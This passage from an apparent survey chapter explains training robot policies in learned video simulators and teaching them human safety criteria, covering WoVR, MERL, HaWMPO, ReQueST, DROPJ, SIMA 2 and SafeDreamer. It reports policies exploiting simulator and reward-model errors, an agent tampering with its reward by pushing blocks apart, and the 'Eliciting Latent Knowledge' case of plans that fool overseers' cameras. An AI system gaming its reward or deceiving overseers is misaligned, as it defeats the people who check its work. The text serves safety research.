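Since late 2025, several groups have applied these ideas to VLA policies for robots. Most of them test on *LIBERO* (2023), a benchmark for studying how robots transfer knowledge between tasks. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes its 130 standardized tasks, in which a robot arm handles household objects. Researchers commonly use four sets of ten tasks. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the things to pick up, Goal varies what to do with them, and Long contains longer tasks. LIBERO runs in a conventional physics simulator, which serves as the real environment in the comparisons below.

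*WMPO* (2025) trained a VLA policy by reinforcement learning entirely inside a learned video simulator, and included a step to align the simulator with the policy's behaviour. *WoVR* argues that WMPO still largely treats the simulator as a drop-in replacement for the real environment, and does not directly address the danger that errors accumulate and the policy exploits them. In its example, a robot arm grasps an object in the simulated video and the attempt counts as a success, but the grasp fails when the real arm makes the same movements. The simulator has therefore rewarded the policy for a movement that does not work.

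WoVR's main precaution is to start some rollouts close to the moment that decides the task. If a rollout starts from the beginning, the simulator has to generate the gripper's whole approach to the object, and its errors along the way may turn a failure into a success. For the later starts, WoVR gives the simulator the first frame of a recorded attempt and four consecutive frames from shortly before the critical moment. In the example, the simulator then correctly predicts the failure. Choosing the moment separately for every recording would take a lot of work, so WoVR uses one starting time per task, based on when the original policy usually has difficulty.

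WoVR also refits the simulator once, after the policy has changed. The developers collect 1,500 attempts by the original policy, train the simulator on them and improve the policy inside it. They then collect 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, refit the simulator and continue training the policy. Before the refit, the success rate in the simulator sometimes kept rising while the rate in the real environment lagged. Afterwards, the two rates matched more closely.

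The researchers started with a policy trained to imitate one demonstration of each task, and gave every method 2,500 real attempts per group of tasks.

| Method | Average success | Success on Long |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on the real attempts only | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

WMPO did not improve success on the long tasks, where errors have the most time to grow. The differences were smaller with a stronger starting policy, trained on all the demonstrations. WoVR raised that policy's average success from 88.1% to 96.0%, and WMPO raised it to 92.4%.

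The researchers also tested three tasks on each of two physical robots, with 30 trials per task. On a Franka arm, success rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On an AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO. The Piper succeeded in 26 of 90 trials instead of 14, so the improvement is probably real, but the robot still failed most of the time.

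A further experiment on the Spatial and Object tasks removed one safeguard at a time. The complete system scored 82.5%. It scored 79.7% when all rollouts started from the beginning, and 77.5% when all 2,500 attempts came from the original policy, so that the simulator never adapted to the improved policy. With only the first 1,500 attempts, it scored 75.8%. Adding attempts by the improved policy therefore helped much more than adding attempts by the original policy. But the original policy scored 50.0% on these tasks, so most of the gain was achieved without refitting the simulator.

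Much of the rest probably comes from a better simulator. WoVR's video model always uses the first frame of the attempt as a fixed reference, which keeps the scene from drifting. Its developers also added noise to the other input frames during training so that the model would tolerate its own small mistakes. At every rollout length they tested, its videos were closer to the real recordings than those of WMPO's simulator. When developers can improve a simulator this much, doing so may matter more than restricting its use.

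### MERL: using as much simulation as the measured error allows

WoVR's developers decide in advance where rollouts start and when to refit. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) instead adjusts the use of the simulator continuously, in a system called Model-Evolving Reinforcement Learning (MERL). In each round, the policy makes six attempts in the real environment, and MERL refits its simulator to them. It then replays recorded actions in the simulator and measures two errors: how far the predicted images are from the recorded ones, and how badly a small reward model judges the robot's progress. A weighted sum of the two, smoothed over rounds, gives an overall error e, which MERL converts into a confidence between 0 and 1:

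c = 1 / (1 + (e/e_ref)^κ)

The constant e_ref is the error at which confidence is one half, and κ sets how sharply confidence falls beyond it. Confidence then determines the weight of simulated experience in training and the length of the rollouts:

share = 0.05 + 0.90c

length = 8 + 24c steps, rounded down

For example, if κ is 2 and the error equals e_ref, simulated experience gets half the weight and rollouts last 20 steps. If the error doubles, the share falls to 23% and the length to 12 steps. If the error halves, they rise to 77% and 27 steps. MERL adjusts both because, in its analysis, the distortion from simulation grows with the product of share, length and error. Cutting the share alone would still let the policy learn from long, unreliable rollouts.

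An average can hide a few very bad predictions, so MERL also assesses each eight-step piece of a rollout. No recording shows what would have happened after a simulated action, so another network predicts the simulator's error. This network learns from recorded attempts, where the true outcome is known. Pieces with a low predicted error are more likely to enter training, and the weight of each piece that enters shrinks exponentially with its predicted error, down to a minimum.

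The researchers tested MERL on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the conditions of LIBERO's tasks so that a policy can't succeed by repeating what it memorized. The starting policy succeeded 30.2% of the time. All the trained versions were allowed the same number of real attempts.

| Simulator | Use of simulated experience | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 77.2% |
| Frozen | Fixed | 73.3% |
| Frozen | Adjusted to error | 75.1% |
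| Refitted | Fixed | 76.2% |
| Refitted | Adjusted to error (MERL) | 79.7% |

Training with simulated experience gave lower success than training on real attempts only, unless MERL both refitted the simulator and controlled how much the policy learned from it. Refitting alone was not enough, which is the clearest evidence among these studies that an up-to-date simulator can still make a policy worse. MERL's advantage over using no simulator was a modest 2.5 percentage points, and it needed about 11% fewer rounds to reach a high success rate. In a separate comparison over three training runs, MERL averaged 79.7%, WoVR 77.8% and WMPO 75.4%.

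The predicted errors had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual errors for the second piece of a rollout, and 0.64 for the third and fourth pieces. Policies trained on pieces from the most trusted third did better throughout training than policies trained on the same number of pieces from the least trusted third, by 3.2 points on average.

On a physical arm, MERL succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 24 using a refitted simulator alone and 22 using no simulated experience. These policies learned only from 50 demonstrations per task and collected no new data on the robot. With so few trials, the plausible success rates overlap, ranging from 65% to 90% for MERL and from 45% to 74% for refitting alone.

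### HaWMPO: discounting dubious successes

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, kept the simulator fixed after its initial training and changed only the reward. A separate network gives each eight-frame piece of simulated video an unreliability score, H, between 0 and 1. The reward for that piece becomes

R̂ = (1 − αH)R

The constant α sets how much the score H reduces the reward for a success. When H is 0.5, a success earns 0.85 instead of 1 if α is 0.3, and 0.5 if α is 1. A failure always earns 0, so the method reduces the reward only for apparent successes, including the false ones that do the most harm.

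To train the scoring network, Chen and colleagues had the simulator generate video for recorded actions. They compared this video with the recordings on image content, scene depth and object motion. A fourth measure rated the quality of the generated images by themselves. The network learned to predict the average of the four measures without seeing the real outcome.

The average success rate on LIBERO's Spatial, Goal and Object tasks rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 56.8% for WMPO. The same system without the score, which amounts to WoVR without its refit, reached 60.9%. The score therefore added 2.8 points on average. It raised the success rate by 8.0 points on Spatial and 2.6 on Object, but lowered it by 2.4 on Goal.

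The baseline is also weaker than expected. Chen and colleagues' reproduction of WoVR succeeded on 49.6% of Object tasks, while the version without a refit in WoVR's own experiments succeeded on 77.2%. The missing refit cannot explain that difference. A score that helps with a poor simulator may help less with a good one. On a physical robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, against 29 for WoVR and 27 for the starting policy, but these differences are too small to show which method is better.

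The results depended on α. A value of 0.3 worked best for Spatial and Object, but on Goal it gave 61.6% success, below the 64.0% reached without the penalty. Raising α to 1 increased success on Goal to 66.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of a larger α on Goal to more severe accumulated errors in those tasks. A developer could find the right value only by comparing trained policies in the real environment.

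To check the scoring network, people labelled 50 simulated video clips and judged 18 unreliable. When an unreliable clip was paired with a reliable one, the network scored the unreliable clip higher 94% of the time, with a plausible range of 86% to 99%. Ranking by image quality alone was right only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture does not indicate a correct prediction. Yet image quality makes up a quarter of the network's training target.

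### Errors that a reliability estimate misses

All of these methods except the reference-policy penalty need some indication of where the simulator is wrong. Disagreement between simulators does not reveal a mistake that all of them learned. Suppose the warehouse recordings mostly show workers stepping back, so all three simulators now place the worker two metres from the robot. Because they agree, u is zero and the short route keeps its full score. Training ten more simulators on the same recordings would not help. Similarly, the three simulators that Singh trained on a recording of flawless walking almost never predicted a fall, so comparing them would have given little warning that the robot was about to fall over.

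The policy can also learn to exploit a learned score. HaWMPO compares attempts within a group by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the spread. If every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only through H, and the division cancels α. Even with a small α, the policy then trains at full strength towards whatever the scoring network rates as reliable. This may favour movements that the simulator predicts well, but it also favours movements that the scoring network wrongly rates as reliable. The test on 50 labelled pieces of video provides little evidence about this risk, because the video came from recorded attempts rather than from a policy trained to raise the score.

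The errors these networks measure may also differ from the ones that matter. Showing a worker half a metre from her true position changes only a small part of the image, while showing a large stack of boxes in the wrong colour changes much more. MERL partly avoids this by including errors in judging progress, but progress towards the shelf is unrelated to the distance from a worker.

Even an accurate uncertainty estimate can keep the policy from learning to handle rare dangers. Recordings contain few near misses, so the estimated uncertainty is highest there. MOReL would end a rollout that reached one, and MERL would give it little weight. The robot might learn to avoid workers, but not what to do when someone steps out in front of it. WoVR's starting points instead concentrate practice on moments when things go wrong, but only where a real recording of such a moment exists, and only for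 failures at the task.

### Faults that remain when predictions are right

Keeping a policy close to a reference policy preserves the reference's bad habits as well as its good ones. Suppose the people who drove the first warehouse robots were in a hurry, so the reference policy takes the short route in 99 of 100 deliveries. Suppose also that the simulator and the reward are now both correct, and the long route scores 0.458 and the short one 0.402. With β at 0.1, the penalty that protected the robot from a faulty simulator now keeps it on the short route beside the worker, and it takes the long route in only 1.7% of deliveries. A smaller β would let the robot improve, but it would also let it exploit any remaining errors, because the penalty treats real and false improvements of the same size alike, whatever the value of β.

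The other methods offer even less protection against a wrong criterion. If the simulator correctly shows the worker half hidden by a shelf but the judge model fails to detect her, there is no prediction error to penalize. Shortening rollouts, checking that simulators agree and penalizing high unreliability scores would still let the policy learn to drive past her. MERL checks its reward model against records of whether attempts succeeded, but those records contain no information about workers.

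A reference policy can help in such cases without anyone planning it. Careful drivers keep away from workers, slow down at corners and avoid rushing up behind anyone, even if no reward covers these things. A policy that stays close to their driving keeps some of this behaviour, even where the judge model would have rewarded something worse. How much it keeps depends on β and on how people drove in the developer's recordings. The robot experiments didn't measure this behaviour, because their tests counted only whether the robot completed its task.

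## Teaching human criteria with simulated behaviour

A policy that stays close to careful human driving picks up some unstated criteria incidentally. Developers can also teach criteria deliberately, by asking people to judge simulated rollouts and training a reward model to predict their judgements. This lets people judge dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. For example, a learned simulator can show a robot rushing past a worker, and someone can mark the clip as unacceptable.

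### From comparisons to rewards

Most people find it hard to put a number on a clip but fairly easy to say which of two clips they prefer. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these preferences to rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

R(A) is the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts for the moments in clip A, and R(B) is the corresponding sum for clip B. Only the difference between the two sums matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing.

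Suppose clip A shows the warehouse robot driving straight past the worker, and clip B shows it waiting until she has moved. An early version of the reward model gives A a total reward of 0.8 and B a total of 0.2, which means it predicts a 65% chance that a person prefers A. The person picks B, so the label for A is 0. Training then lowers the rewards in A and raises those in B, in proportion to the gap between the prediction and the label, here 0.65. Once B's total is 2 higher than A's, the model predicts only a 12% chance for A, so the gap is 0.12 and the correction is smaller.

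After hundreds of such comparisons, the model has to rely on something in the images that explains people's choices, ideally the distance between the robot and the worker. But each preference covers a whole clip, and the label doesn't identify which moment decided it.

### Choosing what to show

People can watch only so many clips, and random rollouts are mostly uninformative. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST that constructs clips worth asking about. It adjusts a simulated rollout until it does as well as possible on one of four measures:

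- **Disagreement** between several reward models trained on the same labels. A label here is likely to change their predictions.
- **High predicted reward.** Some of these clips show behaviour that the reward model wrongly favours.
- **Low predicted reward.** These clips add examples of unsafe behaviour and let the person check whether the model has the right idea of it.
- **Novelty**, or distance from every clip that already has a label. This helps early on, when the reward models' disagreement is still a poor guide.

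The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward models train on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. Reward hacking shows up in the clips with high predicted reward. If the warehouse reward model fails to detect the worker half hidden by a shelf, a search for high-scoring rollouts may well produce one in which the robot drives past her. A person who notices her arm sticking out can mark the clip as unsafe before any real robot tries the manoeuvre.

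The search also has to keep the clips realistic. It maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is one of the four measures, p(τ) is the probability that the simulator assigns to the rollout τ, and λ sets how much realism counts. If λ is too small, the clip may make no sense to the person watching. If it is too large, the search never strays far enough from the recordings to find anything unusual.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. It started near the goal during training but near the trap in the final test. A comparison method that collected feedback only on behaviour in the training environment never learned about the trap, and its agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly identified every unsafe position, and its agents never entered the trap.

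This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The user was a program that knew the true rewards. Reddy and colleagues also set λ to zero for this task, so the search could choose queries about any position in the square, whether or not the agent could reach it. They designed the task as a sanity check in which realistic clips should fail. In a car-racing game, where the clips are images of a car on a road, the most realistic clips worked best.

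### Human raters and a cliff edge

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with people. The agent had a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. The arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to avoid the edge, and the researchers trained a video simulator on the recordings. Judging took one contractor only about ten hours. The contractor drew a curve for each clip, giving a reward between −1 and 1 at every moment, rather than comparing clips. The curve was supposed to rise as the agent approached an apple and turn negative near the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions. The next 200 came from searches for the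 highest and lowest predicted rewards.

The finished agent ate two apples on average, while an agent acting at random ate one. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent given the true rewards ate all three, but it fell off more than 900 times during training even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes as they explored.

Rahtz and colleagues then repeated the procedure without any recording that contained a fall, and the agent was about as safe as before. In Singh's experiment, by contrast, training on a recording without falls led to policies that always fell. The results probably differ because Rahtz's contractor gave negative rewards for being near the edge, which the recordings did show, so the agent could learn to keep away without the simulator having to predict a fall. This is good evidence that people can teach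 an agent to respect a limit even when no recording shows it being crossed.

Teaching with simulated behaviour works when there is some warning of danger, such as a cliff edge or a worker getting closer. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation goes from safe to unsafe the instant the gripper opens. They suggest recording similar accidents with plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator will generalise.

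Another version of the arena tested tampering. Two red blocks stood among the apples, and the distance between them determined the agent's reward. The conventional agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, and largely ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent had learned from human disapproval to stay away from the blocks, and it was the only one that could do the task, although it still bumped into them fairly often in the smaller arenas. People can easily see an agent knocking into a block, but Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may find ways of tampering that people cannot recognise.

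The instructions in the experiment also left out the main criterion, that the agent should eat the apple. The contractor followed them and produced curves that rewarded being close to an apple, so the agent could score best by walking up to one and standing there. The researchers had to add a hand-written bonus of 100 for moments when the predicted reward dropped suddenly from high to low, which usually meant that the agent had eaten the apple.

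### DROPJ: driving in the simulator and giving a reason

Constructing clips by search is slow, and the person has to wait for them. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, measured more than three minutes of computing per clip in the car-racing game, or about four hours for the 75 clips used for one of ReQueST's best models. In their method, DROPJ, a person drives inside the learned simulator with the arrow keys, and ten drives of about 30 seconds were enough. The person explores freely and goes off the road on purpose, since nothing real can get damaged.

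A program then cuts the drives into short clips and shows them in pairs. For each pair, the person first says whether each clip is safe, and compares the two only if both are. These answers determine the training label.

| Clip A | Clip B | Preference | Label for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not needed | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | A | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | No preference | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not needed | 0.5 |

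The reward model is trained to predict the label, which is 1 if A wins because B is unsafe and 0.75 if A wins for any other reason, such as speed. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.75 means that A's reward exceeds B's by ln 3, or about 1.1. In a speed comparison, training therefore moves the gap towards 1.1 and shrinks it if it is larger. No finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps widening the gap in a safety comparison. Safety comparisons also start with a larger correction. When the model predicts 0.5, the correction is 0.5 for a safety comparison and 0.25 for any other.

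Kazantzidis and colleagues use this difference in the size of the corrections to prove that safety comparisons have more influence during training. They word their theorem more strongly, saying that reward models trained with safety reasons put safe behaviour ahead of other goals, but the proof doesn't establish that. Experiments are needed to show whether the car then drives safely.

The main experiment used 500 comparisons by one person and ten test drives for each method. Asking about safety lengthened the work only from 62 minutes to 66. The resulting car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, and it slowed down for bends where the others sometimes slid off. It also covered less of the track and scored significantly lower than the best car trained on plain preferences. The researchers suggest plain preferences for an actual race and DROPJ for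 a city centre. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent scored higher than any of these cars, about 2,800, after roughly 50,000 steps on the grass.

A second person labelled the DROPJ clips independently. The car trained on those labels scored 2,086 on average and never touched the grass, though it came close slightly more often. The second labeller treated borderline cases at the edge of the road as safe, while the first marked them unsafe or skipped them. The two people agreed on 98% of the safety-related pairs that both answered, and on 77% of the rest. But both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the simulator had generated something impossible, so the high agreement applies to the clearer cases.

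The method tolerates some kinds of error better than others. When the researchers deliberately corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car drove only slightly worse. When the errors were in answers about safety, the method still worked to some extent with up to about 10% of those answers wrong, but it failed beyond 15%.

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. The person names the most serious problem in a pair, and each type of problem has its own label. In a version with potholes but no other cars, lowering the pothole label from 1 to 0.95 produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Lowering the grass label instead had the opposite effect. With other cars present, lowering the collision label also led to more pothole hits, because collisions pushed the car into potholes. The labels let a developer trade one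 harm for another, but unlike an explicit limit, they do not set a maximum for any harm.

The labels in the table also treat any two unsafe clips as equal, so the model does not learn which is worse. In the warehouse, passing the worker at 1.4 metres would count the same as running her over. The car may also have learned the colours of its surroundings more than the idea of a road. Changing the colour of the grass or the road alone did little harm, but changing both made the driving much worse. A delivery robot that learned to avoid orange vests rather than people would have the same problem.

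### Planning instead of training a policy

The DROPJ car and Rahtz and colleagues' apple-collecting agent both plan as they go instead of training a policy. The car simulates 15 possible sequences of actions, each 15 steps long, such as braking or driving straight on after a left turn. It adds up the predicted rewards, carries out the first four actions of the best sequence and then plans again from the latest real image. The apple-collecting agent chooses among 128 random sequences of 100 steps and carries out the first 50.

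Planning makes errors in the reward model less harmful. Picking the best of only 15 options weakens the optimizer's curse, whereas policy training can amplify an error over thousands of updates. A planning mistake also affects only the next few actions before the agent observes the real world again. And if the developer corrects the reward model, the next plan uses the correction, whereas a trained policy doesn't change until it is retrained.

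The car still repeats a mistake whenever the same situation comes up, and it can plan at most 15 steps ahead. It also needs the simulator and the reward model running while it drives. Planning suits a small car in a game, but a VLA policy that controls a robot arm has far more possible movements than 15 candidates could cover. So the safety results from both experiments are only weak evidence of what would happen if a policy trained against the same reward model for a long time.

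### Judge models in place of people

Closed-loop training can require judging thousands of rollouts, so many developers use a judge model. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind that improved with no further human demonstrations. A Gemini model proposes a task that the agent can probably manage, such as gathering berries, based on the current scene. The agent attempts the task, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts and the cycle repeats, with the task-setting model focusing on skills where scores are low.

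The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. The agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it succeeded at all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

The same judge supplied both the rewards and these scores, so the scores would rise whether the agent got better at the tasks or at whatever else the judge scores highly. The SIMA Team wrote the judge's instructions to match human preferences on a small set of paired videos, but does not report how often the judge and people agree. In other tests of the agent, people did the judging, and the team collected five ratings per video because raters do not always agree.

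A separate test supports the claim that the agent improved. A person gave it one instruction after another to work through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player must make or build to progress. The trained agent got much further than the original one and built a shelter within an hour. Whether it built a shelter doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so at least part of the improvement was real.

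The team also ran the cycle inside Genie 3, the video simulator. The agent practised tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. Its scores also rose on most tasks in natural scenes it had not practised in. This experiment had no counterpart to the shelter, because one model generated the scenes and another judged the results.

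### How a weak judge limits training

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, evaluated their judge, an off-the-shelf vision-language model called Qwen3-VL. They trained a video simulator on 90 robot tasks from LIBERO, then used it to improve a policy on four LIBERO sets not included in the simulator's training data. The policy started with one demonstration of each new task. Qwen3-VL judged each simulated attempt five times, and the policy earned a reward only if at least four of the verdicts were "success".

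The table gives the policy's gains in percentage points, measured in LIBERO's own physics simulator. The last column is for a policy trained directly in that simulator with correct rewards.

| Task set | Simulator with no data on the new tasks | Simulator with 10 demonstrations | Simulator with 500 attempts | About 2,560 real attempts, correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 11.2 | 18.6 | 27.4 | 14.2 |
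| Object | 0.8 | 13.8 | 33.4 | 32.4 |
| Goal | 8.0 | 6.2 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Long | 15.6 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 2.2 |

A better simulator made an enormous difference on Object but very little on Goal. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which they tested on about 10,000 real attempts from each set. It did well on three sets, but on Goal, 39% of the attempts it approved had failed, and it rejected three-quarters of the successful attempts. The last column supports their explanation. With correct rewards, the policy improved nearly as much on Goal as on Spatial, so the tasks themselves do not seem to be the obstacle.

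However, a judge's accuracy on real videos doesn't precisely predict how useful it is in training. Robometer, a reward model built for robots, was even less accurate than Qwen3-VL on Goal. But with the weakest simulator, it led to a gain of 9.6 points on Goal, compared with 4.6 for Qwen3-VL under the same conditions. With the slightly better simulator, Robometer's gain was 1.0 points, compared with 6.0 for Qwen3-VL.

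Training with a bad enough judge makes the policy worse than it was before. With the weakest simulator, using a small classifier trained on only ten demonstrations per set as the judge reduced average success from 43.4% to 31.7%, with declines on all four sets. A general-purpose judge was the better choice with so little data.

On a physical robot arm, the full method raised success from 60 to 86 of 120 trials across four tasks. Success meant completing the task, as in the other robot experiments. A judge that reliably recognises a spoon in a bowl may still be poor at noticing that the arm came too close to someone's hand.

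### When the simulator draws the wrong thing

People and judge models can judge only what the simulator shows them. Suppose it again shows the worker stepping back after three steps, when the real worker would stay put. A rater sees the robot pass at a comfortable distance and correctly approves the clip, but the result is a false success.

How much this damages the reward model depends on how people give their judgements. In the apple experiment, the reward model looks at one image at a time and learns from a curve that gives each moment its own value. People have good reason to approve an image with nobody near the robot, even if the simulator should never have generated it. The fault is only in the simulator, and the developer can refit it without collecting new judgements. A preference between whole clips is riskier because it also gives credit to the moments before the worker stepped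 back, when the robot was heading straight for her. The reward model may learn to favour driving at people, and correcting the simulator later would not change that.

Raters catch some errors because the picture looks wrong, and DROPJ lets them skip these clips. Skipping prevents bad labels, but the reward model then learns nothing about situations the simulator renders badly. The car may still simulate these situations when it plans, and the reward model will still score them.

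Wang and colleagues look for false successes automatically. When the judge approves a simulated attempt, they rerun the same actions in the simulator with different random noise, and they discard the attempt if the judge rejects the second video. The check raised average success by 2.9 points with the weakest simulator and by 2.6 with the slightly better one. It helped most on long tasks, where random errors have the most time to build up. Like a comparison between simulators, it misses errors that recur in every run.

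### Blind spots in the reward model

Even with a perfect simulator, a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. Training a policy searches for whatever the model scores highest, and the model probably scores some possible situations far too highly. Similarly, of all possible images, the one that an image classifier scores as most dog-like is usually a strange pattern that looks little like a dog.

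The usual reply is to keep asking people as the policy changes, so that they see and label each blind spot it finds. This is safe only if the agent can try the behaviour once without serious harm. An agent that plans ahead may find a harmful course of action in its simulator and carry it out successfully on its first attempt, before anyone can object.

ReQueST partly answers this objection, because people see the highest-scoring behaviour before the agent acts in reality. But the search for clips needs to be at least as thorough as the policy's own later search. Rahtz and colleagues showed people 100 clips with high predicted reward, which may be plenty for an agent that chooses among 128 random sequences but is probably far too few for a policy that trains on millions of simulated steps. A stronger policy can find a manoeuvre that the reward model overrates and the search for clips missed.

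DROPJ omits this check to save time. Its clips show what a person chose to do in the simulator, including the mistakes they thought to make. People are good at thinking of obvious dangers, such as driving onto the grass, but are much less likely to think of an odd sequence of steering movements that happens to confuse a neural network. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, training the reward model on human driving first and then running a few rounds of ReQueST's search.

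Developers can also penalise the agent for entering situations unlike any that people have judged. This is easier than judging those situations correctly, but it has the same drawback as other penalties for uncertainty.

### Information that the picture leaves out

A simulated clip can be accurate and still mislead the person who watches it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, 2021) analyses this problem. In its main thought experiment, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes certain actions, and people approve the plan if the diamond is still visible at the end of the predicted video. A thief could steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video would then show a diamond, and people would approve the plan that led to the theft. Yet the model may have had to represent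 the theft internally to predict the video correctly.

The Center asks how to get that information out. An obvious approach is to train an additional network, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the model's internal state. People would supply the right answers where they know them. But a reporter that predicts what a person would conclude from the video would fit those answers as well as one that translates what the model's internal state contains about the diamond. The two reporters give different answers only when the video fools people, and people can't supply the right answer in those cases.

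In the warehouse, for example, suppose a worker walks behind a tall shelf just as the robot passes within a metre of her. An accurate simulator must keep track of her position to show her coming out at the other end. A rater watching the clip sees an empty aisle and approves. DROPJ's reward model receives the simulator's memory as well as a compressed version of the image, so it might have access to her position. But every label comes from what a person saw, and if people consistently approve clips like this one, training doesn't teach the reward model to use her position.

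Ordinary remedies work well here. A clip that runs a few seconds longer shows the worker coming out, so the rater can infer where she must have been. A second camera above the aisle would show her directly, provided that the simulator's training data include that view. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a harder problem, in which a system can find plans that fool every camera, so adding more cameras isn't enough. None of the robots or game agents described above does this. The agent that pushed the red blocks apart did tamper with its reward, but in full view. The argument matters more for future agents that can search over a wide range of plans, and it is strong for them because it applies even when people are careful.

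### What more questions and real footage can repair

Asking people more questions can correct the reward model wherever they recognise a problem in the clips they see, but it cannot correct the simulator that generates the clips. In the apple experiment, the agent's performance levelled off after about 250 curves, with an average of one apple still uneaten. More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped, so the remaining failures must mostly have come from the simulator, the planning method or the kind of question.

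Comparing simulated clips with real footage can reveal the simulator's errors. A developer can take a simulated clip that people approved, have the robot carry out the same actions, and show the real video to the same raters without telling them whether it is real or simulated. If they now reject it, the simulator was wrong. Footage from additional cameras can also reveal important things the usual view hid. But if the raters don't recognise a harm when they see it, or nobody has told them that it counts, they will approve the real video too.

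The comparison is also hardest to make for the most dangerous behaviour. A developer can check a simulated clip of the robot taking the long route by having the real robot do the same, but cannot safely have it speed towards a worker. Replacing the worker with a mannequin lets the developer test whether the robot brakes in time. But a mannequin doesn't react, so the test cannot show whether the simulator correctly predicts how a frightened person would respond, such as by jumping aside or freezing.

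## Enforcing explicit limits on costs, actions and updates

A reward model, even one trained with DROPJ's safety labels, lowers the reward for unsafe behaviour but doesn't forbid it. When people can state a limit in advance, such as how often a robot may come within 1.5 metres of a person, developers can enforce it more directly. They can limit the policy's costs during training, check each action before the robot carries it out, or check each update before the agent learns from it.

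### A budget for costs

The deduction in the warehouse robot's reward put a price on being close to people, and someone had to guess that price. A constrained decision problem keeps the two criteria separate. The robot earns reward for deliveries and runs up a cost, here 1 for every step it spends within 1.5 metres of a person. The developer sets a budget b and looks for the policy π that solves

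maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

where J_R and J_C are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost.

The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a price but adjusts the price automatically:

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of [J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b)]

In practice, training alternates between the policy and the price, λ:

1. Train the policy for a while on reward minus λ times cost.
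2. Estimate the policy's total cost, J_C.
3. Add η(J_C − b) to λ, where η is a small step size, but never let λ fall below zero.
4. Return to the first step.

In the warehouse, the short route has a delivery value of 0.548 and a cost of 7.3, while the long route has a value of 0.458 and no cost. Suppose the budget is 0.73 and η is 0.001. With λ at zero, the robot takes the short route and exceeds the budget by 6.57, so λ rises to 0.0066 and then to 0.0131. The short route's value minus λ times its cost is then 0.452, which is less than 0.458, so the robot switches to the long route. The long route is under budget, so λ slowly falls until the robot takes the short route again. In the long run, λ stays around 0.012 and the robot takes the short route in one delivery out of ten, which makes its average cost equal to the budget.

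A budget limits only an average. A tenth of the deliveries still take the robot past the worker for a full second, and the method does not ensure that this risk is spread evenly among workers. With a budget of zero, λ can only rise, so the robot soon stops using the short route permanently.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) applies this method inside a learned simulator that predicts both a reward and a cost at every step. One version trains a policy on 15-step simulated rollouts that start from recorded observations. Another plans while acting, by simulating many sequences of actions and identifying those whose predicted cost is within the budget. If there are enough of these, it favours the ones with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, it favours the sequences with the lowest predicted cost.

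The tests used Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots must reach a target or push a box without hitting obstacles. A robot that stays still has no cost, so a low cost is only impressive alongside a high reward. On five tasks with camera images as input, the trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that combines a Lagrangian with several plausible simulators, and its cost was 94.3% lower. Planning earned more reward than the trained policy when the obstacles moved. The trained policy was better at pushing a box because it learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, which the planner's short search had difficulty discovering.

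However, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) later tested the trained-policy version of SafeDreamer on similar tasks and found that it generally did worse than LAMBDA on both reward and safety. The two groups used different training procedures, so the 94.3% figure may depend heavily on the settings of the first comparison.

### Allowing for errors in the simulated cost

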